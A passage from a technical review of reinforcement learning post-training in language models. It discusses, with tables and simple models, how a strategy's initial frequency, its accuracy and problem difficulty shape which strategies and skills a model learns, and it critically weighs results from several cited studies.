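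Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path to noise in the reward. A single score for a whole answer credits good and bad steps alike, and averaging over many answers leaves mainly the most frequent successful patterns. When they added artificial noise to supervised training, the straight-line fit improved from 43% to as much as 58%, so noise seems to be part of the explanation. They also show that, for a lazy model, every GRPO update points roughly in one fixed direction, the average gradient of the starting model's successful outputs. If 99% of those outputs are bare numbers, they account for 99% of that average. In that case, laziness adds to the advantage of a high initial rate, because later updates keep following the direction set by the starting model's successful outputs.

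### Training on only the easy or only the hard problems

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the predicted slow learning in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, discarded those that the trained model never solved, and sorted the rest into difficulty levels by how often it solved them. They trained a separate copy of the original model on each level.

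The copies trained on easier problems improved clearly, while those trained on the hardest hardly improved at all. Training on hard problems alone removes competition from easy ones, so hard problems' small share of the batch can't be the only obstacle to learning them. But the sorting favours this result. The hardest level consists of problems that the model seldom solved even after reinforcement learning, so the first run had already failed to teach them. A fairer test would sort problems by the original model's accuracy.

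Gradients were also smaller on harder problems, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign of slower progress. That is reasonable within one kind of task, since *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that larger gradients tend to come with larger gains in reward within a task but not across tasks. But smaller gradients aren't evidence that the model represents those problems poorly, because a low solve rate makes σ small and shrinks the gradient regardless of the model's features. Dividing each gradient by σ would isolate the part that depends on the model's internals.

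They also measured pass@128 on three mathematics tests. They ran the same comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, without the easy set.

| Model and training set | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama, no training | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
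| Llama, all problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, hard only | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hard problems expand what a model can solve, but the table gives that claim little support. Compared with the untrained model, Qwen gained 1.1 and 0.2 percentage points on two tests and lost 0.9 points on Minerva. On MATH-500, 0.2 points is one problem out of 500. Llama lost 3.2 and 2.2 points on two tests and gained 0.2 on the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

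A comparison between the training sets is more convincing. Training on only the hard problems gave a higher pass@128 than training on the full set in all six cases, by 0.6 to 7.4 points. But this could be because the hard problems changed the model less, so it lost less of what it could already do.

The results on problems that the untrained model had never solved are better evidence of new ability. Pass@128 on these problems rose steadily as Qwen trained on hard problems for up to 2,048 steps, so the model could slowly learn to solve some harder problems. Over the same period, its pass@128 on the full tests fell because it forgot how to solve some other problems. The straight-line approximation also became less accurate, which suggests that the model left the lazy regime.

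### Features that are easy to extract

All of these experiments compare prompts of different difficulty. An older experiment comes closer to testing the choice between two routes on one prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews. The continuation had to be positive if the prompt contained a target feature and negative if it didn't. A second, irrelevant feature accompanied the target in the training prompts, so a model could follow either feature and produce exactly the same rewarded outputs.

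The researchers measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature before reinforcement learning. They trained a small classifier to recognise the feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels with it. A classifier that learns the feature from a few examples needs few bits. They then varied the share of training prompts that contained the irrelevant feature without the target. A model that follows the irrelevant feature is penalised only on these prompts.

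Two of the tasks used the same two features with their roles swapped. One feature was a dash at the start of the prompt, which took 160 to 170 bits, and the other was an even number of spaces near the beginning, which took about 900. The model followed the dash when it was the target, even if no training prompt separated the two features. When the number of spaces was the target, the model kept following the dash until it had seen many training prompts that separated them. Across the six sentiment tasks, when no training prompt separated the two features, the model followed the target more often the easier it was to detect relative to the irrelevant feature.

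Cruz and colleagues also found that harder targets needed more prompts with contrary evidence. The table's last column gives the share of these prompts at which the model earned a high reward when only the irrelevant feature was present.

| Target feature | Irrelevant feature | Bits for irrelevant ÷ bits for target | Contrary prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film", not "movie" | Prompt begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
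| High score out of ten | Extra word after the score | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The trade-off is plausible, but three tasks are weak evidence for it. The first two ratios differ by less than their combined margins of error. In the third task, the model probably never learned the target. When half the prompts are contrary examples, a negative continuation is correct for 75% of all prompts, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write one every time. That policy earns a high reward on the contrary prompts without detecting any feature. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed to reach a good reward on prompts with neither feature.

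The preference for the more detectable feature is still the clearest evidence here that representation matters in its own right. When no training prompt separates the two features, the rollouts and rewards are the same whichever one the model follows, so the initial rate of positive or negative text can't favour the dash over the number of spaces. However, both features belong to the prompt, and GPT-2 is a small model. Nobody has shown that the same preference determines whether a modern model answers directly or reasons first.

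Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked how the internal features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct changed across 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols and formatting, such as breaks between solution steps and delimiters around formulas. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

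Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity raised the share of outputs with the required answer wrapper from 9% to 60%, slightly more than the 53% that training achieved. Accuracy, measured without regard to format, changed only a little. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding those to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Shifting the model's activity by a fixed amount along directions it already had was enough to produce the format but not to improve its reasoning.

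Initial success rates don't obviously explain why the model learned the format first. Before training, it used the wrapper in only 9% of outputs. Its accuracy ignoring format was 30% when early progress levelled off and had changed little by then, so it probably started above 9%. One difference is that the wrapper is the same on every problem, so what the model learns from a success on one problem applies to all the others.

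### How often a route is sampled and how far one sample moves the model

The softmax model of competing routes leaves out this kind of sharing, because reinforcing a route there raises only that route's own score. A kernel puts it back:

dz_i/dt = Σ_j K_ij p_j A_j

Here p_j is how often the policy samples route j, A_j is that route's advantage, and K_ij is how much reinforcing route j raises the score of route i. Setting every K_ii to 1 and all other entries to 0 gives the earlier softmax rule. With a different kernel, a rarer route can improve faster than a common one. Suppose a policy takes one route 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, their advantages are equal, and reinforcing one does not change the other's score. If reinforcing the rarer route raises its score eight times as much per sample, its score rises at a rate of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the common route.

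In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) analysed such a kernel token by token. One part of the kernel depends on how similar the model's final internal features are in two contexts. As long as these similarities are not negative, this part's contribution to the update from a rewarded sample raises the sampled token more than any other, even in unrelated contexts. The average similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. A tag that opens every answer should therefore gain from successes on all prompts, while the tokens in a worked solution vary between problems. However, this part of the kernel hardly distinguishes between contexts. Tomihari argues that learning anything more specific depends on the other part, which reflects how the features change.

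This kind of sharing may also explain why one of Clay and colleagues' models learned the film quotation from sparse reward, while another improved little on a competition problem with a similar initial success rate.

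## When accuracy decides which strategy wins

When two strategies earn the same reward, training favours the more common one. But two strategies rarely earn the same reward, because one usually reaches the correct answer more often. The more accurate strategy can then become dominant even if it starts out rare or takes more tokens. In *ARM*, for example, plain GRPO converged on the longest of four answer formats. In this section, "easy" means more common before reinforcement learning, except in the discussion of answer length, where it means shorter.

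The cases suggest that a harder strategy can win if the model samples it often enough and it earns clearly more reward. Most of the evidence fits this, but two results from the same study are difficult to reconcile with it.

### Models trained on known mixtures of solution styles

Developers seldom publish their models' training data, so it is usually hard to tell which strategies a model had available before reinforcement learning. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining small models from scratch on general mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable style. TinyGSM solves each problem with a Python function that always has the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains the solution in prose. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K,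 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and counted how often each style appeared in their answers.

One style took over in every mixture they tried, usually during the first pass through the training problems, and the largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. In models with 150 million parameters the winner was usually TinyGSM, the style in which those models were most accurate after pretraining. Three runs separate accuracy from initial share:

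| Model and collections | Most common style at first | Most accurate style at first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 (62%, against 28%) | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 (similar shares) | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion parameters, all three collections | One of the code styles (prose was rarest) | TinyGSM | Prose |

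Initial accuracy predicts the winner better than initial share does. In most of the 150-million-parameter runs, the style that was most accurate at the start won. The first and third rows show the most common style losing. Neither measure predicts the winner every time, since prose won in the larger model although it was the rarest style and less accurate than TinyGSM.

The clearest failure is the run with eight passes, in which the model moved almost entirely to the less accurate style and its overall accuracy fell. GRPO produced the same winners as PPO on both OpenMathInstruct1 mixtures, so the reversal was probably not an accident of one run. However, both algorithms started from the same pretrained models, and another model pretrained on the same mixture might behave differently.

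Something besides the common style's head start must have contributed to the fall in accuracy. A small step along the exact gradient raises the expected reward even when it mainly strengthens the more common style, so accuracy should still have gone up. Possible causes of the fall include noisy gradient estimates, steps that were too large, or a difference between the training and test problems.

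For the larger model, Zhao and colleagues suggest that prose won because a model of that size is better able to answer correctly in prose. The outcome may then depend on the accuracy a style can reach with training rather than its starting accuracy. Consistent with this, a 1-billion-parameter model whose only solution collection was TinyGSM finished less accurate than one that also had OpenMathInstruct2 and settled on prose. But gradient updates depend on current rewards, not future ones. In the simple softmax model, a style that is both rarer and less accurate than the best one can only become rarer relative to it. Prose must therefore either have overtaken TinyGSM in accuracy early in training or gained more from each success.

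### How a difference in accuracy enters the update

The earlier worked example treated failure as a separate outcome, so each route always earned its reward. A solution style is different, because an answer in any style can be wrong. Suppose a policy uses style A with probability p and style B otherwise, and that their accuracies are fixed at a and b. The mean reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Style A therefore has an advantage of (1 − p)(a − b), and style B has one of −p(a − b). Substituting these into the softmax update gives

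d/dt log(p / (1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p)(a − b)

The sign depends only on which style is more accurate. That style gains share from the first update, and its initial share affects only how fast it grows. The table shows how long it takes to reach half of all outputs, in the same units of training time as before.

| Initial share of the more accurate style | Time if it is 5 points more accurate | Time if it is 50 points more accurate |
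|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 133 | 13 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 10,100 | 1,010 |

For a rare style, the time to take over is roughly 1 / (2 × share × accuracy gap), so a larger gap can make up for a smaller share. A style that starts at 1% with a 50-point gap takes over sooner than one that starts at 10% with a 5-point gap. These figures assume exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from sampled groups, a run may end before a very rare style has appeared often enough to take over.

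The result also requires every output to be in one of the two styles. If many outputs are in neither style and are wrong, the less accurate style can still be more accurate than average and become more common at first. In Zhao and colleagues' mixture with four passes, about 10% of outputs were in neither code style. If all of those were wrong, TinyGSM would need to be about 1.09 times as accurate as OpenMathInstruct1 to gain on it from the start.

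The required ratio is higher if training reinforces particular correct answers without making the whole style more likely. The outcome then depends on each style's share of the correct answers, so TinyGSM would have to be 62/28, or 2.2, times as accurate. A language model probably falls between these two cases. If the true ratio was between 1.09 and 2.2, a modest change in the pretraining data could have changed which style won, as doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data did.

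Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same kind of choice with any number of reasoning patterns, each with a fixed success rate. They proved that the best pattern takes over quickly if the model's overall accuracy is higher than the success rate of every other pattern. This condition always holds with two patterns, but with more, the second-best pattern may also beat the average and can then delay the best one for a long time. In their example of a slow case, the model starts out using the best pattern 5% of the time and the second-best 70%. Their upper limit on the delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern's starting share shrinks, although the actual delay may be much shorter.

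They also trained models with PPO on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. In each task, the model moved towards the patterns that succeeded most often. They measured a pattern's success rate by giving the model the beginning of an answer that followed the pattern and letting it finish. Some success rates hardly changed during training, most clearly in the number puzzles, so much of the improvement there came from choosing better patterns. Another language model sorted many of the answers into patterns, which makes the categories less certain than the fixed markers in *Echo Chamber*.

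Models that were free to choose a format ended up giving only answers, without thinking first. By this analysis, that result need not contradict the condition, because thinking first may have been too rare at the start of training.

### Sending each problem to the suitable strategy

A policy can use different strategies for different problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) designed a task in which each of two strategies is better on half of the problems. The task uses arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1. This system is a finite field, meaning that it has finitely many numbers and allows division by any of them except zero. In each prompt, arbitrary symbols stand for the eleven numbers, so the model can't rely on the ordinary arithmetic it already knows.

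An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result and asks for the starting number. Suppose, in arithmetic modulo 11, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. Backward reasoning undoes the operations: 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = 10. Forward reasoning carries the unknown through the operations to get x + 4 = 3, then solves for x. Both strategies work on both types of problem, but forward reasoning is more natural for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

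Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. One version was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a third on a mixture with a randomly chosen strategy for each problem, so the examples didn't show which strategy suited which type of problem. All three versions solved about 80% of new problems of this length. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

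| Solutions in fine-tuning | Inversion | Evaluation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Mixed | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The single-strategy models levelled off near 50% and 60%, because they had no good method for the other type of problem. The mixed model learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, and reached at least 95% with all three random seeds.

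Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection and consider it the main cause of the improvement. They distinguish it from strategy improvement, in which the model gets better at carrying out a strategy. As a rough estimate from the table, perfect selection with the accuracies from before reinforcement learning would give about 70%, a gain of about 23 points. Improving both strategies while still choosing between them at random would give about 55%, a gain of about 8 points. Selection alone therefore adds more, but the full gain of 49 points needs both. Backward reasoning on inversion also rose from 39% to 96%, so success rates don't always stay fixed, contrary to what Chen, Li and Zou assume.

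The model sorted problems by strategy within about 40 training steps, but its accuracy within each type kept improving long afterwards. When the researchers used only two- to five-step problems for reinforcement learning, the mixed model reached 60.0% on the longer problems, while the single-strategy models got slightly worse.

Both parts of the condition hold here. The mixed model had learned from equal numbers of forward and backward solutions, so it could sample either strategy. A different strategy was far more accurate on each of the two types of problem, and the prompt showed which type it was, so training didn't have to eliminate either strategy. Bu and colleagues' theorem about rare chains of reasoning doesn't cover a policy like this.

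Changing the proportions of the two problem types tests whether a frequently rewarded strategy spreads to problems it doesn't suit. When 90% of training problems are evaluation problems, forward reasoning should earn about nine times as many rewards as backward reasoning. Yet the model used forward reasoning on only about 90% of problems, and its overall accuracy was close to perfect.

This success depended on the training settings. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried a learning rate five times higher, with four combinations of group size and KL penalty. The mixed model's final reward was 96% with one combination but only 51% to 54% with the other three, about what the single-strategy models earned. They do not report which strategies these models used, but one likely explanation for the low rewards is that large early updates eliminated a strategy before the model had learned where it was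 useful.

The model also needed some experience of a strategy before reinforcement learning could strengthen it. In another experiment, each problem had three to five parts, and each part after the first used the answer to the previous one. Reinforcement learning improved performance considerably if fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without them, reinforcement learning did not improve performance, even though the model could already solve each part separately.

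### Longer answers that are correct more often

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer during training, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning generally favoured short answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) explains how a minority of long answers can become the majority. The main task is to multiply d numbers, each either +1 or −1. A short answer gives only the final product, and a long one gives every running product. The final product is very hard to learn in a single step, but each running product needs only one multiplication.

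The researchers pretrained small transformers on mixtures of long and short answers. With 50 numbers and 25% long examples, the models gave long, correct answers about 25% of the time and otherwise guessed, with a 50% chance of being right. This made their accuracy 62.5% when the researchers sampled answers at random. When they instead took the most probable token at each step, the models always gave short answers, so accuracy was no better than chance.

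The model switches to long answers once they make up more than a third of its outputs. The first number in a long answer equals the first input, and a short guess equals it half the time. If p is the share of long answers, the ratio of long to short answers among outputs that begin with this number is p to (1 − p)/2. After this number, the model is therefore more likely to continue than to stop when p exceeds (1 − p)/2, which happens when p is above one third.

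Reinforcement learning can push the share past this threshold quickly. One of the methods they tested, STaR, trains the model on its own correct answers. All the long answers pass this filter but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double in each round:

p → 2p / (1 + p)

A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round and 57% after two. Even a share of 0.1% would pass one third after nine rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified linear model. In their transformer experiments, GRPO and REINFORCE also raised accuracy to 100% within a few iterations, while the answers lengthened from 1 number to 50.

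They found similar behaviour in five-digit multiplication, which closely resembles the choice between a bare number and a worked answer. Only a quarter of the training examples showed the working. After GRPO, accuracy rose from almost zero to as much as 100%, and the answers became longer. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which included the reasoning. GRPO quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on complete reasoning. In each case, worked answers were longer and less common, but the model sampled them regularly and they were correct much more often.

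Longer answers do not always mean that a more accurate strategy has won. When Tsilivis and colleagues began reinforcement learning too early in pretraining, the model's answers could get longer without the model learning the task.

Part of the lengthening seen with GRPO comes from the algorithm, which divides each answer's loss by its length and so weakens the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. When they removed it, answers still grew longer as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once progress slowed, and wrong answers were much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that most of the growth in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO came from wrong answers, while correct ones stayed about the same length. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain why longer answers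 became more common in that run.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers get longer even on problems the model already solves every time, in both training and test sets. Accuracy does not directly explain this either. When all the answers in a group are correct, the group produces no update, so the added length must come from training on other problems. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new line of thought, became more frequent on both easy and hard problems. A habit that helps on hard problems may carry over to easy ones.

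The token limit can also affect which strategy wins. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model first trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and learned to shorten its reasoning. After the developers raised the limit to 16,000, its average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. These results are consistent with longer reasoning winning because it succeeds more often, though some of the accuracy gain may have come from answers that the old limit would have cut off.

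Beyond some point, longer answers stop improving accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. According to *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), training settles on longer reasoning for harder tasks and shorter reasoning for more capable models, and the length was similar across five algorithms. A more capable model needs fewer written steps to be accurate, so it gains less from a long answer.

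*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, and that reinforcement learning often shortens answers early in training. Models write more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so the first finding doesn't show that shortening an answer makes it more accurate. A fair test would compare short and long answers to the same problem.

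### A rare method that fits within a token limit

A strategy that starts out rare can also be the shorter one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying replacement rules. During pretraining the model saw only single rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". It could later combine these into what the researchers call a macro, turning "bae" directly into "a". The easy strategy is to apply one rule at a time, as in pretraining.

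They limited each answer to 256 tokens, which was too short for a single-rule solution in 40% of the training problems. GRPO first strengthened single rules, but macros began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and overtook them at around 12,500. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved none of the test problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, it could solve some of them within 16 attempts.

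Because of the token limit, macros earned clearly more reward on the long problems, where even a perfect sequence of single rules earned nothing. The model still learned the easy strategy, single rules, first, so the order in which a model learns two strategies doesn't show which one it will finally prefer. If training had stopped after 5,000 iterations, single rules would have been dominant.

"Often enough" is harder to define in this case. The model rarely produced complete solutions to the long problems at first, but it could practise useful macros on shorter ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how often reductions appeared in the pretraining data and how often one reduction followed another. Macros did not reliably appear when consecutive reductions were rare, and adding more reductions without putting more of them in sequence made little difference. The model apparently needed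 practice at doing several reductions in a row before it could learn to combine them.

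## Easy problems before hard ones across a training set

An update that helps on one prompt can help or hurt on another because both prompts use the same model parameters. Responses to different prompts don't compete for probability the way two strategies for the same prompt do. In this section, an "easy" problem is one the model already solves fairly often, usually because the solution takes few steps.

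When a training set mixes easy and hard problems, models tend to improve on the easy ones first. Some researchers think easy problems hold back progress on hard ones, while others think easy problems make hard ones learnable. Each side supports its view with a theory and experiments with language models.

### Ray interference

The idea that easy problems get in the way comes from work on game-playing agents. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, asked why an agent that trains on several skills at once often learns them one at a time, with long plateaus in between. They found that this happens when two conditions hold together:

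- Improving one skill makes another worse, which can happen when the skills share parameters.
- The agent learns a skill more slowly the worse it is at it. This is normal in reinforcement learning, where the agent generates its own training data.

Their smallest example has two prompts and two possible actions. Action A is correct for the first prompt and action B for the second. The policy has one parameter for each prompt and a third that makes A more likely on both, so raising the shared parameter helps on the first prompt and hurts on the second. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates on the two prompts, and let g₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). Exact policy gradients then give

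dJ₁/dt = 2g₁² − g₁g₂

dJ₂/dt = 2g₂² − g₁g₂

In each equation, the first term is what the policy learns from that prompt, and the second is interference from the other prompt. Success on the first prompt falls whenever g₂ is more than twice g₁. Schaul and colleagues call the region where this happens a winner-take-all region.

Suppose the policy starts with a 5% success rate on the first prompt and 30% on the second. Then g₁ is about 0.05 and g₂ is 0.21, so the weaker skill gets worse. Solving the equations shows that the stronger skill passes 90% at about t = 9, while the weaker one falls to 1.2%. The interference fades as the stronger skill approaches 100%, but by then the weaker one succeeds so rarely that it improves very slowly. It returns to 5% only at about t = 95 and reaches 50% at about t = 110.

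The table shows how long the weaker skill would take to reach 50% from the same start under other conditions.

| Training method | Effect of each skill on the other | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Harmful | 110 |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning | Helpful | 6 |
| Supervised learning | Harmful | 3 |

Supervised learning avoids the plateau because its gradient doesn't shrink when success is rare. There is also no long plateau without interference. If the shared parameter helps on both prompts, the minus signs in the equations become plus signs, and learning the stronger skill speeds up learning the weaker one.

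Schaul and colleagues found that a policy with eight prompts and eight actions typically learned a few skills and then added the others one at a time. Each plateau was much longer than the one before. One explanation they give is that interference weakens the last skills throughout the earlier stages.

Interference is built into this example because the two prompts require opposite actions. Schaul and colleagues note that skills can also help each other, and that many complex training runs show no plateaus. The example shows what happens if easy and hard problems pull the parameters in opposite directions, but not how often this happens in a language model.

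### A ladder of difficulty

Huang and colleagues analysed a case in which training on easy problems also helps the model solve hard ones. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of L operations to apply in order. The model can already carry out any single operation, so reinforcement learning only has to teach its attention layer, which looks up earlier text, to find the right operation at each step. The model earns a reward only if the final state is correct.

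Let Δ be the probability of taking the correct step minus the probability of taking any one unrelated step. Since the second probability is usually tiny, Δ is roughly the model's accuracy per step. Huang and colleagues show that, once correct steps are much more likely than mistakes,

success rate ≈ Δ^L

gradient ∝ Δ^L (1 − Δ)

The gradient is tiny when the model almost never completes a problem, and it shrinks again when the model makes almost no mistakes. The table gives approximate success rates for problems of three lengths, assuming the same accuracy per step at every length. (In the model Huang and colleagues analysed, longer lists also make each step harder.)

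| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.5% | 0.00001% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 98% | 90% | 74% | 40% |

At 70% accuracy per step, only the five-step problems provide a useful signal. Training on them raises the accuracy of each step until the model can also learn from the 15-step problems, and training on those raises it enough for the model to learn from the 45-step problems. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

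The curriculum can stall if the gap between difficulty levels is large. The model may almost stop failing on the short problems, leaving them with almost no gradient to provide, before it is accurate enough to make progress on the long ones. Huang and colleagues prove that when each length is a moderate multiple of the previous one, the longer problems start to provide a signal before the shorter ones stop. When the multiple is very large, a long plateau precedes a sudden rise. The plateau is longer than in the moderate case by a factor that grows as a power of the number of possible states.

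When a small transformer was trained on problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress spread from the shorter problems to the longer ones. When it was trained only on problems of 5 and 35 steps, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout training, even though they were shorter than the 45-step problems.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on multiplication using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The model's accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps when it trained only on products of two three-digit numbers, or only on products of two four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. They then compared a mixture of every length from three to nine digits with a mixture of only three, six and nine digits. The model trained on every length learned one length after another, and its accuracy on the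 hardest problems rose above zero. That accuracy stayed at zero when the mixture had wide gaps between lengths.

Both mixtures for this model had the same maximum difficulty, which makes them a good comparison. Nine-digit problems made up a third of the mixture with gaps and only a seventh of the other, so the model did worse with gaps despite training on more of them. The comparison for the larger Qwen3-4B-Base is weaker because its mixture with gaps went up to 18 digits and the other only to 10.

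All the problems in this theory depend on the same skill, finding the next operation in the list. Their gradients point in nearly the same direction, so the kind of interference Schaul and colleagues describe can't occur. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the number of steps. Hard problems in practice may also require rare knowledge or different kinds of reasoning, such as planning and search.

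### Simple examples in a chain-following task

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that simple training problems can be necessary. In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, and then gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down other points first, and its output ends when it names the last point of either chain. It earns a reward if that point is correct.

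Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, a transformer of fixed depth can't always find the answer in a single step. It can find it by following the links one at a time. Problems that start near the end of their chain are simple because they take fewer steps.

Ran-Milo and colleagues use s-simplicity mass to measure how common simple problems are in a training set. It is the share of problems that start at most s steps from the end. For example, if 20% of the problems start at most three steps from the end, the 3-simplicity mass is 0.2.

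They prove two results for a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, trained with exact gradients:

- Suppose a share c of the problems start within some fixed number of steps of the end. After a training time of at most the order of n² / (cε²), the model moves forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε at every step, even on problems longer than any it trained on.
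- Suppose every problem requires more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length. Then the distribution of the model's outputs stays within ε of where it started for a training time of at least ε² exp(κn), where κ is a positive constant.

Doubling the length of the chains therefore multiplies the first time limit by four but squares the exponential in the second. The first result also requires no problems of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think only their proof needs this condition, since training on all difficulties at once worked in their experiments.

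The difference arises because the reward is less informative when the model starts farther away. If the model jumps to a distant point instead of following a link, it becomes equally likely to finish on either chain, so it has a 50% chance of earning the reward. Suppose it jumps at 20% of steps and otherwise moves forward. From two steps away, it completes 64% of attempts without a jump and succeeds 82% of the time. From 20 steps away, it completes only 1.2% without a jump and succeeds 50.6% of the time. Almost half of its attempts from that distance succeed by luck, and those successes provide no information about which steps were good.

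The model earns plenty of rewards on the long problems, but hardly any come from following the chain. This is a different problem from never sampling a success.

The reward also allows very inefficient solutions, such as moving back and forth along the right chain until reaching its end. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe the model's tendency to take the direct path as an implicit bias towards efficient reasoning. However, they assume that before training the model is already more likely to step forward than backward. This assumption favours the efficient solution from the start, so the result doesn't show that policy optimisation would find it otherwise.

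They also tested whether simple problems help real language models. Each prompt contained a shuffled list of equations in 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and asked for the value of one variable. A problem's difficulty was the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the answer. They trained two models with GRPO and tested them on the hardest level:

| Difficulty levels in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
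|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| All up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the models learned almost nothing from training on only the hardest problems. They did far better when trained on problems up to level 10, which excluded the hardest level.

A follow-up comparison rules out variety as the explanation. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. The two training sets had the same number of levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Training on only the very simplest problems also failed.

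These results qualify the exploration account of sparse reward. At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both correct and wrong answers, so nearly every hard prompt produced an update. The models still learned almost nothing from the hard prompts. When answers are easy to guess, the share of rewarded rollouts is a poor measure of how often the model samples the right method.

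### When adding easy problems hurts

On competition mathematics, adding easy problems can have the opposite effect. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. In two more runs, they added either 256 or about 1,000 problems that it could already solve some of the time. They then repeated all three runs with a second copy of each hard problem that included their partial-solution hints. The table shows average accuracy on the hard problems without hints, which was 0.6% before training.

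| Training problems | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

Without hints, adding easy problems greatly reduced accuracy on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference. A simpler possibility is that the hard problems received less training. If every run used the same total number of rollouts, adding 1,000 easy problems would have cut the rollouts for each hard problem to about a fifth.

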